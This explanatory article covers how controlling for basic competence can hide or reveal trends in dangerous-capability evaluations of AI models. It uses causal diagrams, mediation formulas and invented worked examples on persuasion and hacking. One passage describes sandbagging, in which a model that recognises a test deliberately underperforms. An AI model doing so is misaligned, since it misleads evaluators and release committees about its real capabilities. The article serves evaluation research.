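# When controlling for basic competence hides or reveals trends in dangerous AI capabilities

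## What controlling for basic competence means

Controlling for basic competence means holding fixed the ordinary abilities that an AI safety test presupposes, such as writing coherently and following instructions, and checking whether anything specific to the dangerous ability remains. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) provide an early example, though newer models have long overtaken the ones they tested. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, they found that larger language models wrote more persuasive political messages than smaller ones. Once they adjusted for whether the messages were legible, on topic and on the requested side, the advantage of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. This could mean that size never made models better persuaders, only more likely to produce a usable message, or that producing a usable message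 is how size made them better persuaders. Both readings fit the data, so whether the adjustment is right depends on the question being asked.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has abilities that would cause serious harm if someone used them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of helping with cyberattacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 scientists and officials discussed, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research, and the ability to operate without human control.

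In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from CSIS, a Washington policy institute, Carter Musheno defines a capability as dangerous if it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm, so an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. A capability is significantly dangerous if it lets more people cause the harm, or if it substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment with which they can do it. Results depend a good deal on the choice of test. In one study that Musheno cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work.

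Developers test their own models, and government institutes and private evaluators also test some of them. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the British government's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In July 2026, the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint study of the Chinese model Kimi K3's hacking skills (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

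Such access is not routine. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute might not get new models from either company, although by December the institute was publishing the OpenAI results just described. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing hacking ability. A month later it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

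Companies and governments base their decisions about releasing models partly on these results, as Bengio and colleagues note. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed a new model by six weeks because, its chief executive said, its misuse classifiers (programs that screen for harmful use) were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also reports that the company has given the outside evaluators METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires companies to disclose the evidence behind their risk management, and public bodies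 may verify it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement, which New York and Illinois have since imitated.

Evaluators also use the scores to forecast, usually by watching for precursor capabilities, which are weaker skills that should appear before the dangerous ones and so give warning. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt that this works, because a precursor may appear at the same time as the dangerous capability or after it. Either way, a release committee needs to know what the model can do now, while a forecaster needs to know why scores have been rising, because a cause that is about to run out won't keep raising them.

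### Capability, propensity and two sorts of competence

Capability is what a model can do, and how well, under stated conditions. Propensity is how readily the model does it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes this distinction from 2023 work by Shevlane and colleagues. It adds that showing a system can complete a task is poor evidence of when the system will attempt it. Either can be high while the other is low. As CSIS observes, an obedient model that helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned. A model may also break its instructions but lack the skill to do much damage. The British institute tested the two OpenAI models with their hacking safeguards disabled, so its result measures capability, not what a member of the public would get from the same models.

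Capability and propensity are harder to separate in actual scores. A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging, and its low capability score then reflects its propensity. This is one reason Barnett and Thiergart treat a test score as a lower bound, since a model that passes must have the ability but a model that fails may have it too. Refusals cause a similar problem in measures of basic competence. If a model declines to write propaganda, a grader who checks only whether the reply argues for the assigned side will mark the refusal as incompetence. An analyst who then controls for competence has partly controlled for willingness, perhaps without noticing.

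Competence can be defined narrowly or very broadly. Hackenburg and colleagues used a narrow measure in the 2024 persuasion experiment. They gave a message one point if its spelling and grammar were mostly correct, one if it stayed on the assigned issue, and one if it argued for the assigned position. The best models at the time already scored three out of three.

A general capability score, at the other end of the range, summarises a model's results across many benchmarks (standardised tests) in one number. *Safetywashing* (2024) used one to find out which supposed safety tests mostly track general ability. Its score was a statistical component that accounts for around 70% of model performance across benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is another general capability score.

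Adjusting for the thin measure differs from adjusting for a broad score. The thin measure has a ceiling, so once every model scores three out of three, the adjustment has no further effect. A broad score has no such natural limit, and it also includes programming, planning and reasoning, which make up a large part of hacking. Tool use falls between the two. A model must be able to open a terminal to take a hacking test, but skill with the terminal soon becomes part of the ability being tested.

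### Four ways to hold competence fixed

Suppose an evaluator has five models, A to E, each a step larger than the last. Every model attempts a dangerous task ten times. An attempt is usable if it is legible, stays on topic and follows the instruction. A grader gives each usable attempt up to ten points for how harmful it would be. Unusable attempts get zero. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Usable attempts (of 10) | Danger score (of 100) | Score predicted from usable attempts | Residual | Points per usable attempt |
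|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 11 | 10 | +1 | 5.5 |
| B | 5 | 22 | 25 | −3 | 4.4 |
| C | 7 | 38 | 35 | +3 | 5.4 |
| D | 8 | 39 | 40 | −1 | 4.9 |
| E | 8 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 5.0 |

The danger score rises with size, by 7.5 points per step on the best-fitting straight line. The evaluator then ignores size and fits a line that predicts the danger score from usable attempts alone. The best fit gives five points for each usable attempt, and the fourth column lists the resulting predictions. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one, which is the part that competence leaves unexplained. Model C scored three points above its prediction and model B three points below. The residuals vary around zero and show no trend with size.

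Regression with a covariate does this in a single step. A covariate is an extra variable that the analyst puts into the equation so as to hold it fixed:

danger score = *a* + *b* × size + *c* × usable attempts

The coefficient *b* is the expected difference in danger between two models one step apart in size but with the same number of usable attempts. For these five models, the fit gives *b* = 0 and *c* = 5, so controlling for usable attempts removes the entire slope of 7.5. Hackenburg and colleagues made this kind of adjustment.

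A partial correlation puts the same comparison on a scale from −1 to 1. The analyst predicts the danger score and size separately from competence, then correlates the two sets of residuals. In the table, the plain correlation between size and danger is 0.92, and the partial correlation is zero. Removing competence from both variables is important because size and competence move so closely together. If the full regression had given a slope of one point per step, a plot of danger residuals against unadjusted size would have shown a slope of only about 0.13.

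Matching controls for competence without an equation, by comparing models that are equally competent. Models D and E each have eight usable attempts, and they score 39 and 40, so the extra step in size adds one point here instead of 7.5. Researchers can also match models by design. Hackenburg and colleagues used the same data to train all their open models to follow instructions, and compared sizes within one model family where they could. This equalises the training behind competence, but the models may still differ in competence.

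The last form is the easiest to overlook because it often happens before analysis begins. The evaluator throws out the unusable attempts and averages the rest. In the final column, these averages range from 4.4 to 5.5, and the largest model's average is slightly below the smallest model's.

All four methods agree here because of the particular numbers used. With real data they can differ, and the regression may be less reliable than it looks. Size and usable attempts have a correlation of 0.93 in the table, so models of equal competence vary very little in size, and any estimate of *b* depends on that small variation. If a coefficient loses its statistical significance after adjustment, it may be close to zero, or the estimate may just be too imprecise to tell.

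### Two opposite worries

One reason to adjust for basic competence is that raw scores can reflect more than the capability being tested. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, write that existing AI tests often have weak internal validity, meaning that they pick up artefacts of test-taking along with the actual capability. Model A lost eight of its ten attempts to gibberish or to wandering off the subject, so an evaluator who reads the rise from 11 to 40 as a growing talent for harm is misreading a drop in basic failures. The raw score also makes the small model look safer than it may be. If a user could fix its basic failings with a better prompt or some inexpensive training (known as elicitation, which aims at a model's best performance), model A might score somewhere near 50, and so might all the others. Raw scores would also mislead a forecast. These models score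 about five points per usable attempt, so they level off at 50 once all ten attempts are usable, whereas a line drawn through the raw scores keeps rising. The persuasion researchers reasoned in much this way when they predicted an imminent ceiling for short, fixed messages.

The same data also support the opposite worry, that the adjustment can hide a real difference in risk. A person who wants harmful output gets it from model E eight times in ten and from model A twice in ten. Musheno lists reliability among the things that make a capability significantly dangerous, and the adjustment removes this difference in reliability. The flat residuals are calculated correctly, but a release committee that treated them as a measure of risk would wrongly conclude that E is no worse than A.

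A broad competence score increases the risk of this error. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while GPT-6 Astra broke in on every completed run. If general capability had risen between the two models by just enough to predict that jump, the residual for hacking would be zero, even though GPT-6 Astra could still break into the network.

The two sides could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about why competence and danger rise together. Competence may only distort the measurement, or it may be part of how larger models do more harm. The regression coefficients are the same under either assumption, so scoring more models in the same way would not settle the disagreement.

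## Three places competence can occupy in a causal diagram

An analyst who adjusts for competence, or decides not to, is assuming something about why competence and danger rise together. A causal diagram puts that assumption where others can see it. Each variable is a point in the diagram, and an arrow from A to B means that A may directly affect B. Leaving an arrow out is also an assumption, namely that A has no direct effect on B, as Schomaker (2020), in *Regression and Causality*, explains. Grätz (2022), in *When less conditioning provides better estimates*, stresses that drawing the diagram is a theoretical task. The researcher draws what she believes about how the data arose. For the invented models A to E, a natural diagram is

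size → usable attempts → danger score

perhaps with another arrow running straight from size to the danger score, for whatever size adds by other means.

### Confounder, mediator and collider

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) describes three patterns that make up every causal diagram. Below, X is the supposed cause, Y is the outcome, and Z is the variable the analyst might hold fixed.

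A confounder is a common cause of X and Y, so the diagram has X ← Z → Y. It makes X and Y move together even if neither affects the other, and holding it fixed removes the association it creates. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, give the example of a router, a program that chooses which of several models answers a query. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model may look worse in the logs than it is. Difficulty is the confounder here, and comparing the models on equally hard queries solves the problem, provided the log records everything that influenced the router's choice.

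A mediator Z lies on a causal path from X to Y (X → Z → Y). Usable attempts are a mediator in the diagram above, because larger models produce more of them and each one adds to the danger score. Holding a mediator fixed blocks the part of X's effect on Y that passes through it.

A collider is a variable that two others both influence, in the simplest case X → Z ← Y. It creates an association between them only when someone holds it fixed. Suppose a company trains 100 models. Half are good at programming and half reliably refuse harmful requests. The two traits are unrelated, so there are 25 models of each combination. The company releases every model that has at least one of these traits. That includes all 50 good programmers, 25 of which refuse reliably, and the 25 poor programmers that refuse reliably. An evaluator who tests the released models will find that half of the good programmers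 refuse harmful requests and all of the poor ones do. Programming skill seems to make models behave worse, although it has no such effect. *Statistical Control Gone Wrong* describes the general pattern, in which choosing a group for several desirable features creates or exaggerates trade-offs between them.

To estimate the total effect of X on Y, meaning all the change in Y that X produces by any route, the analyst must block every path that creates a false association and leave open every path through which X affects Y. Overcontrol means blocking one of these causal paths by adjusting for a mediator. Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for a consequence of the mediator also partly adjusts for the mediator itself. For example, an evaluator who leaves competence out of the regression but includes the share of replies that passed a spelling filter has still partly adjusted for competence.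 *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* warns that the wrong control can leave an estimate more biased than no control at all.

### How the question changes the role

Competence can be a mediator when we ask whether making models larger makes them more dangerous. A developer chooses a model's size before training gives it any competence, so competence can't affect size. But if larger models follow instructions better and this helps them do harm, part of the effect of size on danger passes through competence, and adjusting for competence removes that part.

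Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether persuasion-specific fine-tuning (further training on examples of persuasive writing) makes models more dangerous. It has ten competent models and ten weak ones. Without the fine-tuning, the competent models score 40 for persuasion and the weak ones 15, and the fine-tuning adds four points to either. To avoid wasting effort on weak models, the laboratory fine-tuned eight of the competent ones and only two of the weak ones. The fine-tuned models average 39 and the others 20, but most of that 19-point gap comes from competence the models already had. Prior competence is a confounder here because it affected both which models were fine-tuned and how they scored. Comparing models of similar competence gives the correct answer of four points.

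The laboratory needs competence scores from before the fine-tuning, because training on persuasive essays may also teach a model to write clearly and stay on topic. A score taken afterwards would include that gain, and adjusting for that score would subtract some of the effect the laboratory wants to measure. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives a rule of thumb against controlling for anything that comes after the cause, unless you want to know the direct effect. Cinelli and colleagues found exceptions, since controlling for some earlier variables introduces bias and controlling for some later ones is harmless. The rule still works for size and for fine-tuning.

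Mistaking a mediator for a confounder is dangerous because the resulting estimate can be wrong but look reliable. *DoWhy* (Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated data in which a treatment raised an outcome by 10, entirely through a mediator. An analyst who adjusted for the mediator, thinking it was a confounder, would estimate an effect of zero with narrow confidence intervals. More data of the same kind would narrow the intervals further without correcting the estimate. Outside knowledge of how the variables relate or a randomised experiment could reveal the mistake.

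### Competence as part of the capability

Sometimes competence and the dangerous capability overlap too much to be drawn as separate things joined by an arrow. Imagine two safecrackers who work by touch. Ruth opens nine safes in ten and Tom opens three. Ruth also has much steadier and more sensitive fingers, and a statistician reports that, controlling for manual dexterity, she is no better at safecracking than Tom. Ruth is still the greater threat to a bank. Cracking a safe by touch consists mostly of feeling the parts of the lock move, so controlling for dexterity removes most of the skill the statistician is trying to compare.

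The adjusted comparison would still be useful for other purposes. If Ruth had succeeded because she had a stolen list of combinations, the gap would have survived the adjustment, and the bank would have learned that a clumsy thief with the list was just as dangerous. If the question were whether a locksmithing course had taught Ruth her trade, and she had been a watchmaker before taking it, her earlier dexterity would be a confounder. And if the examiner had made both of them thread a needle before approaching the safe, some of the gap would reflect a skill that no real burglary requires, and it would be sensible to remove that part.

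Coherence has a similar relation to persuasion. If the outcome is how far readers change their minds, coherence is a mediator, because it is a property of the message that helps cause the change. If the outcome is the model's ability to persuade, writing coherently is part of that ability. In both cases, adjusting for coherence is overcontrol when the question is how persuasive the model is. Adjusting for a mediator still leaves a direct effect with a definite meaning, whereas removing part of the capability may leave only a remainder that corresponds to nothing a model can do.

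One way to test whether a competence is part of a capability is to imagine a model without it. A model that can't put its answer in the format the grader expects might still be able to break into a network, but a model that can't write an intelligible sentence can't persuade anyone. In a hacking test, programming is closer to the second case, because much of hacking is programming. The invented danger scores include competence by definition, because the count of usable attempts is part of the formula.

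### "The trend vanishes after adjustment, so scale does not increase the danger"

For this conclusion to follow, an analyst needs four premises besides the vanished trend:

1. Competence is distinct from the dangerous capability.
2. Competence is not a route by which scale leads to harm.
3. The competence score measures competence well.
4. Nothing else drives both competence and the danger score.

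Coherence is an objection to treating competence as distinct. A defender can reply that many basic failures come from the test run, not the model. If the model wandered off the subject once and a second try would have fixed it, the failure is weak evidence about what the model can do. The reply is fair for a narrow measure of competence, such as whether a message is legible. Even Hackenburg and colleagues' three-point check measures somewhat more than that, since a message for the wrong side can hardly persuade anyone of the right one. The reply has little force for a broad score that includes planning and programming.

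The claim that competence is not a route from scale to harm is where the argument usually fails. The greater reliability of larger models is one such route. There are two good replies, but neither rescues the conclusion as it stands. The first is that developers with more money may build larger models and also train them more carefully after the initial stage. Their resources would then be a common cause:

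size ← developer's resources → competence → danger score

Cinelli and colleagues call such a route a back-door path because it begins with an arrow into the supposed cause. Adjusting for competence blocks this path, but if size also improves competence, it blocks part of the true effect of size too. It would be better to adjust for the developer or the training method, or to compare sizes within one family of models.

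The other reply is to make the weaker claim that scale adds no danger beyond what it adds through competence. This claim is about the direct effect of scale. Adjusting for competence is the proper way to estimate the controlled direct effect, which Cinelli and colleagues define as the effect of X (here, scale) while an intervention holds Z (competence) constant. Such an intervention is sometimes realistic. If any user could make a small model as competent as a large one with a better prompt, the direct effect would be close to what a release committee wants to know. But the committee would still have to worry about the total effect if doing so took skill or expensive training.

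Random error in a competence score doesn't easily explain why a trend has vanished after adjustment, because it tends to leave some of the trend in place. *Risk factors, confounding and the illusion of statistical control*, by Christenfeld, Sloan and colleagues, points out that adjustment usually removes only the linear contribution of imperfectly measured variables. A score that also picks up something else, such as refusals, is a bigger problem because it can remove too much of the trend.

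The last premise can fail even when the analyst wants only the direct effect. Suppose that each step in model size or in the quality of post-training (the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant) adds one point of competence, and that danger equals competence plus size plus post-training quality. Making a model one step larger then adds two points of danger, one through competence and one directly. If two models are equally competent but one is a step larger, the smaller one must have had post-training that was one step better. The larger model gains one point of danger directly from its size, and the smaller one gains a point directly from its post-training, so they are equally dangerous. The trend adjusted for competence is therefore zero, although the direct effect of size is one and its total effect is two.

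Competence is a mediator in this example, but it is also a collider, because size and post-training both influence it. Epidemiologists know the problem of controlling for a collider from the birth-weight paradox, which Cinelli and colleagues retell. Smokers' babies have higher mortality than other babies, but the relationship reverses among those with low birth weight. A plausible reason is that when a non-smoker's baby is very small, something other than smoking must have caused it, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which can be deadlier. In simulations for *Double Machine Learning and Automated Confounder Selection* (2021), an automated method for handling large numbers of controls gave a bias of around 13% even when only one control in a hundred was of this kind, a mediator that shared a hidden cause with the outcome.

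A defender can answer this objection by pointing out that Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models the same instruction training, which removed one likely common cause of competence and persuasiveness. The original models could still differ in their training data.

### "The raw trend rises, so a specific dangerous skill is growing"

The opposite argument also makes a strong assumption, which is that the rise reflects the dangerous skill and not just a drop in basic failures. A criminal doesn't care why a model has become more useful, so the rise supports the claim that the model is more dangerous, but it doesn't show that any specific skill has grown.

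The argument also assumes that nothing else changed along with size. Larger models are often newer, and newer ones may have had more training on material that resembles the test. An analyst might control for release date, developer and so on, and point out that the trend survives. Christenfeld and colleagues consider it a fallacy to infer a cause from this when the controls are badly measured or incomplete. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (2025) uses simulations to work out how much false association remains even as researchers control for more and more confounders.

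Finally, "specific" implies a comparison. If the same models are improving just as fast at finding harmless software bugs, a rising hacking score is not evidence of a skill specific to attacking. The two rates are hard to compare because ten points on one test may not equal ten points on another. This makes specificity difficult to establish, and the burden of proof is on whoever claims it.

### Inferring which abilities come first

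Both arguments depend on which abilities affect which others. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried to infer this from the scores of over 1,500 models on six benchmarks, taken from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for openly available models. Most of these models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, which are the products of the first stage of training. Because a base model influences all the abilities of its descendants, Jin and colleagues treated it as a confounder and analysed the descendants of each base model separately. This is appropriate for studying how one ability affects another, but in a study of scale it would remove most of the effect, because models with the same base have roughly the same size.

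Within each group, the researchers first looked for statistically independent sources of variation behind the benchmark scores. They then searched for three underlying capabilities that could account for these sources in every group, ordered so that each depends only on its own source and the capabilities before it. They tried every way of matching the sources between groups and kept the version that came closest to leaving the sources independent.

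Jin and colleagues found an order of capabilities that runs from general problem solving, through instruction following, to mathematics. These names are interpretations. They called the middle capability instruction following because it closely tracked IFEval, a benchmark of whether models obey explicit instructions, and the last one mathematics because it was almost identical to the score on hard mathematics problems.

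They also tested this more directly by fine-tuning four models on IFEval's own prompts, with answers written by GPT-4. If better instruction following improves mathematics, the models' mathematics scores should have risen. Scores rose from 23% to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29% to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but Llama-3-8B stayed at 5% and Gemma-2-9B fell from 13% to 12%. Jin and colleagues count this test as support and also cite the larger gains of ordinary instruction-tuned models, with the Qwen2.5-14B version averaging 55%. But developers usually change much more than instruction following when they make such models. The direct evidence for an effect on mathematics is therefore modest and comes only from the Qwen models.

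The method rests on strong assumptions. Benchmark scores must be linear combinations of a few capabilities. The combination and the causal order of the capabilities must be the same for every base model, although the strength of each effect may vary. The capabilities can't influence each other in a loop, and their independent sources must not follow a normal distribution. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their model also assumes a causal link between every pair of capabilities, when two of them might only share a cause.

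The result also depends on the choice of models. The published order comes from four base models, all small by current standards, and the researchers left out a fifth that fitted less well. When they added two smaller models, the first capability looked like a trade-off between general and specialised skills rather than general problem solving. The link from instruction following to mathematics remained, which makes it more plausible that instruction following feeds into harder skills. If it does, adjusting for it would be overcontrol in a study of scale. But none of the six benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, so we can only guess whether the same holds for hacking or persuasion.

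### From the question to the adjustment

Grätz complains that researchers on social mobility are often unclear about whether they want to describe a pattern or estimate a causal effect. Evaluators of AI models would benefit from deciding this before they choose their controls. A release committee that asks whether a model exceeds a danger threshold wants a description. The committee doesn't need to know whether the model exceeds it because of better grammar or a specific ability to deceive, so there is nothing to adjust for. The other common questions are causal, and competence plays a different role in each.

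| Question | Role of competence | Adjust for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment threshold: is this model too dangerous to release? | Part of what makes the model dangerous | No. Use the raw score after serious elicitation. |
| Attribution: did this training method make the model more dangerous? | A confounder if measured before the training, possibly a mediator if measured after it | Yes, for competence before the training. No, for competence after it. |
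| Validity: does this test measure the danger it is meant to measure? | A nuisance where the test demands something that the real task doesn't, otherwise part of the capability | Only for demands peculiar to the test, such as an answer format. |
| Forecast: will the danger keep rising as models grow? | A mediator that may reach a ceiling | Do both. Project competence and the danger at a given level of competence separately, then combine them. |

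## Total, direct and indirect effects, with a worked example

As an invented example, suppose a developer has a small language model and a large one, and both write political messages on request. A message completes the task if it is legible, on topic and on the requested side. The small model completes the task in 50% of its messages and the large model in 95%. Failed messages do not change readers' opinions. Completed messages move opinions by an average of 8 points if the small model wrote them and 10 points if the large one did.

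Across all its messages, the small model moves opinion by an average of 0.50 × 8 = 4 points, and the large model by 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points. The large model is ahead by 5.5 points both because it completes more messages and because its completed messages are more persuasive. Competence (here, completing the task) is a mediator. Controlling for it could leave a gap of 0, 1 or 2 points, all defensible answers, depending on what "controlling" means.

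### Four effects and their formulas

Let Y(model, completion) be the average change in opinion that a model's messages would cause at a given state of completion. Let M(small) and M(large) be the completion each model achieves without intervention. Then Y(small, M(small)) is 4 and Y(large, M(large)) is 9.5.

The total effect is the whole change from replacing the small model with the large one:

total effect = Y(large, M(large)) − Y(small, M(small)) = 9.5 − 4 = 5.5

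The controlled direct effect compares the models after someone has set completion to the same chosen value, *m*, for every message:

controlled direct effect = Y(large, *m*) − Y(small, *m*)

It has a separate value for each *m*. The effect is 10 − 8 = 2 if every message is completed and 0 − 0 = 0 if every message fails.

The natural direct effect leaves completion as it would have been under the old model. Imagine that the large model writes as well as it really does, but completes only the messages that the small model would have completed. It would then move opinion by 0.50 × 10 = 5 points:

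natural direct effect = Y(large, M(small)) − Y(small, M(small)) = 5 − 4 = 1

The natural indirect effect is what the large model gains when its completion rises from the small model's level to its own:

natural indirect effect = Y(large, M(large)) − Y(large, M(small)) = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Robins and Greenland (1992) introduced them in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, calling them the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined them for any causal diagram and named them "natural". As *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains, the name emphasises that the mediator keeps its natural variation, whereas a controlled effect fixes it at one value for everyone.

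### Which decision each effect serves

A release committee choosing between the two models as they are needs the total effect, which is 5.5. The other effects matter when someone can change how often a model completes the task.

| Situation | Relevant effect | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Users will run the large model instead of the small one | Total effect | 5.5 |
| Users retry until either model gives them a completed message | Controlled direct effect, task completed | 2 |
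| A filter ruins every message from either model | Controlled direct effect, task failed | 0 |
| Training makes the large model complete these requests only as often as the small one | Natural direct effect | 1 |
| The same training, judged by how much persuasion it takes away from the large model | Natural indirect effect | 4.5 |

If someone built a tool that checked the small model's drafts and raised its completion rate to 95%, its average would rise from 4 to 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, a gain of 3.6 points. Pearl defines the natural indirect effect this way, keeping the cause at its old value and changing only the mediator. Robins and Greenland's version gives 4.5 because it multiplies the same 45-percentage-point increase in completion by 10 points per message instead of 8.

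The gap of 0.9 between these two versions is due to interaction, which means that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Better writing is worth 2 points when the message is completed and nothing when it fails. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* recommends a method by Tyler VanderWeele that reports the interaction separately. For these models it splits the 5.5 points as follows:

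- 3.6 points come from higher completion alone.
- 0.9 comes from higher completion and better writing together.
- 1 comes from better writing in the messages that the small model would have completed anyway.
- 0 comes from better writing in failed messages.

Pearl explains the difference between controlled and natural direct effects with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. A doctor deciding whether patients should take aspirin during treatment needs the drug's controlled direct effects with and without aspirin. A manufacturer that hopes to eliminate the headaches needs the natural direct effect, because patients would still take aspirin for other reasons. If a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only alongside aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero, but the controlled direct effect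 with aspirin is not. Similarly, if the small model had never completed a message, the natural direct effect of switching to the large model would be zero, however well the large model wrote.

Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004), in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, object that natural effects correspond to no policy that anyone could carry out, because nobody can hold each person's mediator at the value it would have taken in circumstances that never arose. The same objection applies to training the large model down to a 50% completion rate, since the requests it then fails might not be the ones the small model fails.

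*Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (Lok, 2015) offers a way round this. An intervention only has to reproduce the overall distribution of the mediator, taking account of whatever also affects the outcome, and leave the outcome unchanged at any given value of the mediator. An experiment could check both conditions by having three groups read messages from the small model, the large model and the retrained large model respectively. If the retrained model completes half its messages and these still move opinion by 10 points, the direct effect is 1 point. If they move it by only 6, the retraining has harmed the writing as well, and the comparison no longer isolates completion.

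### The older regression method

For decades most researchers split effects into direct and indirect parts with a method that Baron and Kenny published in 1986. Lok counted more than 52,000 citations of their article by June 2015. *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas*, a study of depression that used the method, sets out its steps. The researcher checks that the cause predicts the outcome, then that it predicts the mediator, and then regresses the outcome on both the cause and the mediator. The coefficient on the cause in this regression is the direct effect. The indirect effect is the cause's effect on the mediator multiplied by the mediator's coefficient in the same regression.

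With 100 messages from each model, that last regression is

opinion change = *a* + *b* × large model + *c* × completed

The best fit gives *b* = 1.76 and *c* = 8.32. Completion rises by 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.45 × 8.32 = 3.74. The two parts add up to 5.5, but 1.76 is not the answer to any of the questions in the table. The equation has no interaction term, so *b* is a weighted average of the 2-point gap among completed messages and the zero gap among failed ones. The weights depend on how many messages the researcher collected from each model. With 1,000 messages from the small model and 100 from the large one, *b* would be 1.88, although neither model had changed.

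Lok notes that the old method and the natural effects agree when the relationships are linear and there is no interaction. If better writing added 2 points to every message, including failed ones, all the direct effects in the example would equal 2.

Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not give a single indirect effect, because the result depends on where the analyst fixes the mediator. In this example, the result is 3.5 if she fixes completion at success and 5.5 if she fixes it at failure. The problem is worse in a population that Kaufman and colleagues constructed without any confounding. The total effect there is 0.47, and the controlled direct effect is 0.10 at one value of the mediator and 0.57 at the other. Subtraction therefore gives an indirect effect of either 0.37 or −0.10, even though neither the exposure nor the mediator ever prevents the outcome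 in that population.

### What has to be true for the estimates to be right

The arithmetic so far has treated differences between observed messages as effects. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2016) lists four assumptions, taken from Pearl, that justify this for natural effects. Each can fail in a comparison of AI models.

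**The model and the outcome must have no unmeasured common cause.** Suppose the evaluators test the small model in spring and the large one just before an election, when most readers have made up their minds. The date affects both which model readers see and how far their opinions move, so the large model looks less persuasive than it is, and even the estimate of the total effect is wrong. Assigning readers to the two models at random, over the same period, prevents this bias.

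**The model and competence must have no unmeasured common cause.** Larger models are often newer too, so an analyst may attribute completions to size when better training data produced them. Assigning readers at random does not help, because it shows only the effect of swapping one particular model for another. To isolate size, a developer would have to train models of different sizes on the same data.

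**Competence and the outcome must have no unmeasured common cause.** This assumption can fail even in a good experiment. Suppose the evaluators request messages on 100 issues, half of them familiar and half obscure. Both models complete all the familiar ones, but the large model also completes 45 of the obscure ones, while the small model completes none. Readers hold weaker opinions on obscure issues, so a completed message moves them by 12.2 points, compared with 8 on familiar issues, whichever model wrote it. The large model's completed messages then average about 10 points and the small model's average 8, as before. Yet the large model writes no better, and the direct effect is zero. The gap arises because only the large model's completed messages include obscure issues.

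An evaluator who recorded the issue could compare the models on familiar issues alone and find no difference. AI evaluators can also do something medical researchers rarely can: run both models on the same requests, then look at the large model's messages for the requests the small model completed. Robins and Greenland warn that even seeing every subject under both conditions does not separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. When the large model completes a request that the small one failed, the evaluator cannot observe what effect a failed message from the large model would have had. That missing information doesn't matter in this example, because failed messages persuade nobody, but it would matter if a garbled or off-topic message could still sway some readers.

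**The model's size must not affect any common cause of competence and the outcome.** Post-training effort is likely to violate this assumption. Suppose the developer always gives the large model heavy post-training, because more money depends on it, but gives heavy post-training to only one of two equally used versions of the small model. The heavily trained small version completes 75% of its messages, and these move opinion by 9 points. The lightly trained one completes 25%, and these move opinion by 5. Together they complete 50%. Three quarters of the completed messages come from the heavily trained version, so completed messages again move opinion by 8 points on average.

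If someone ensured that every message was completed, the two small versions would contribute equally and average 7 points, so the controlled direct effect would be 10 − 7 = 3. An analyst who compares only completed messages gets 2, because the better small version is overrepresented among them. If she also adjusts for post-training, she compares the large model with the heavily trained small version and gets 10 − 9 = 1. This is even further from 3 because it leaves out the advantage the large model has because its size led to more post-training.

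The correct answer is the average over the small versions, weighted by the proportions in which the developer deployed them, before their messages are selected by completion. This is a simple case of what Robins and Greenland call the G-computation algorithm, and they show that conventional adjustment remains biased in such situations.

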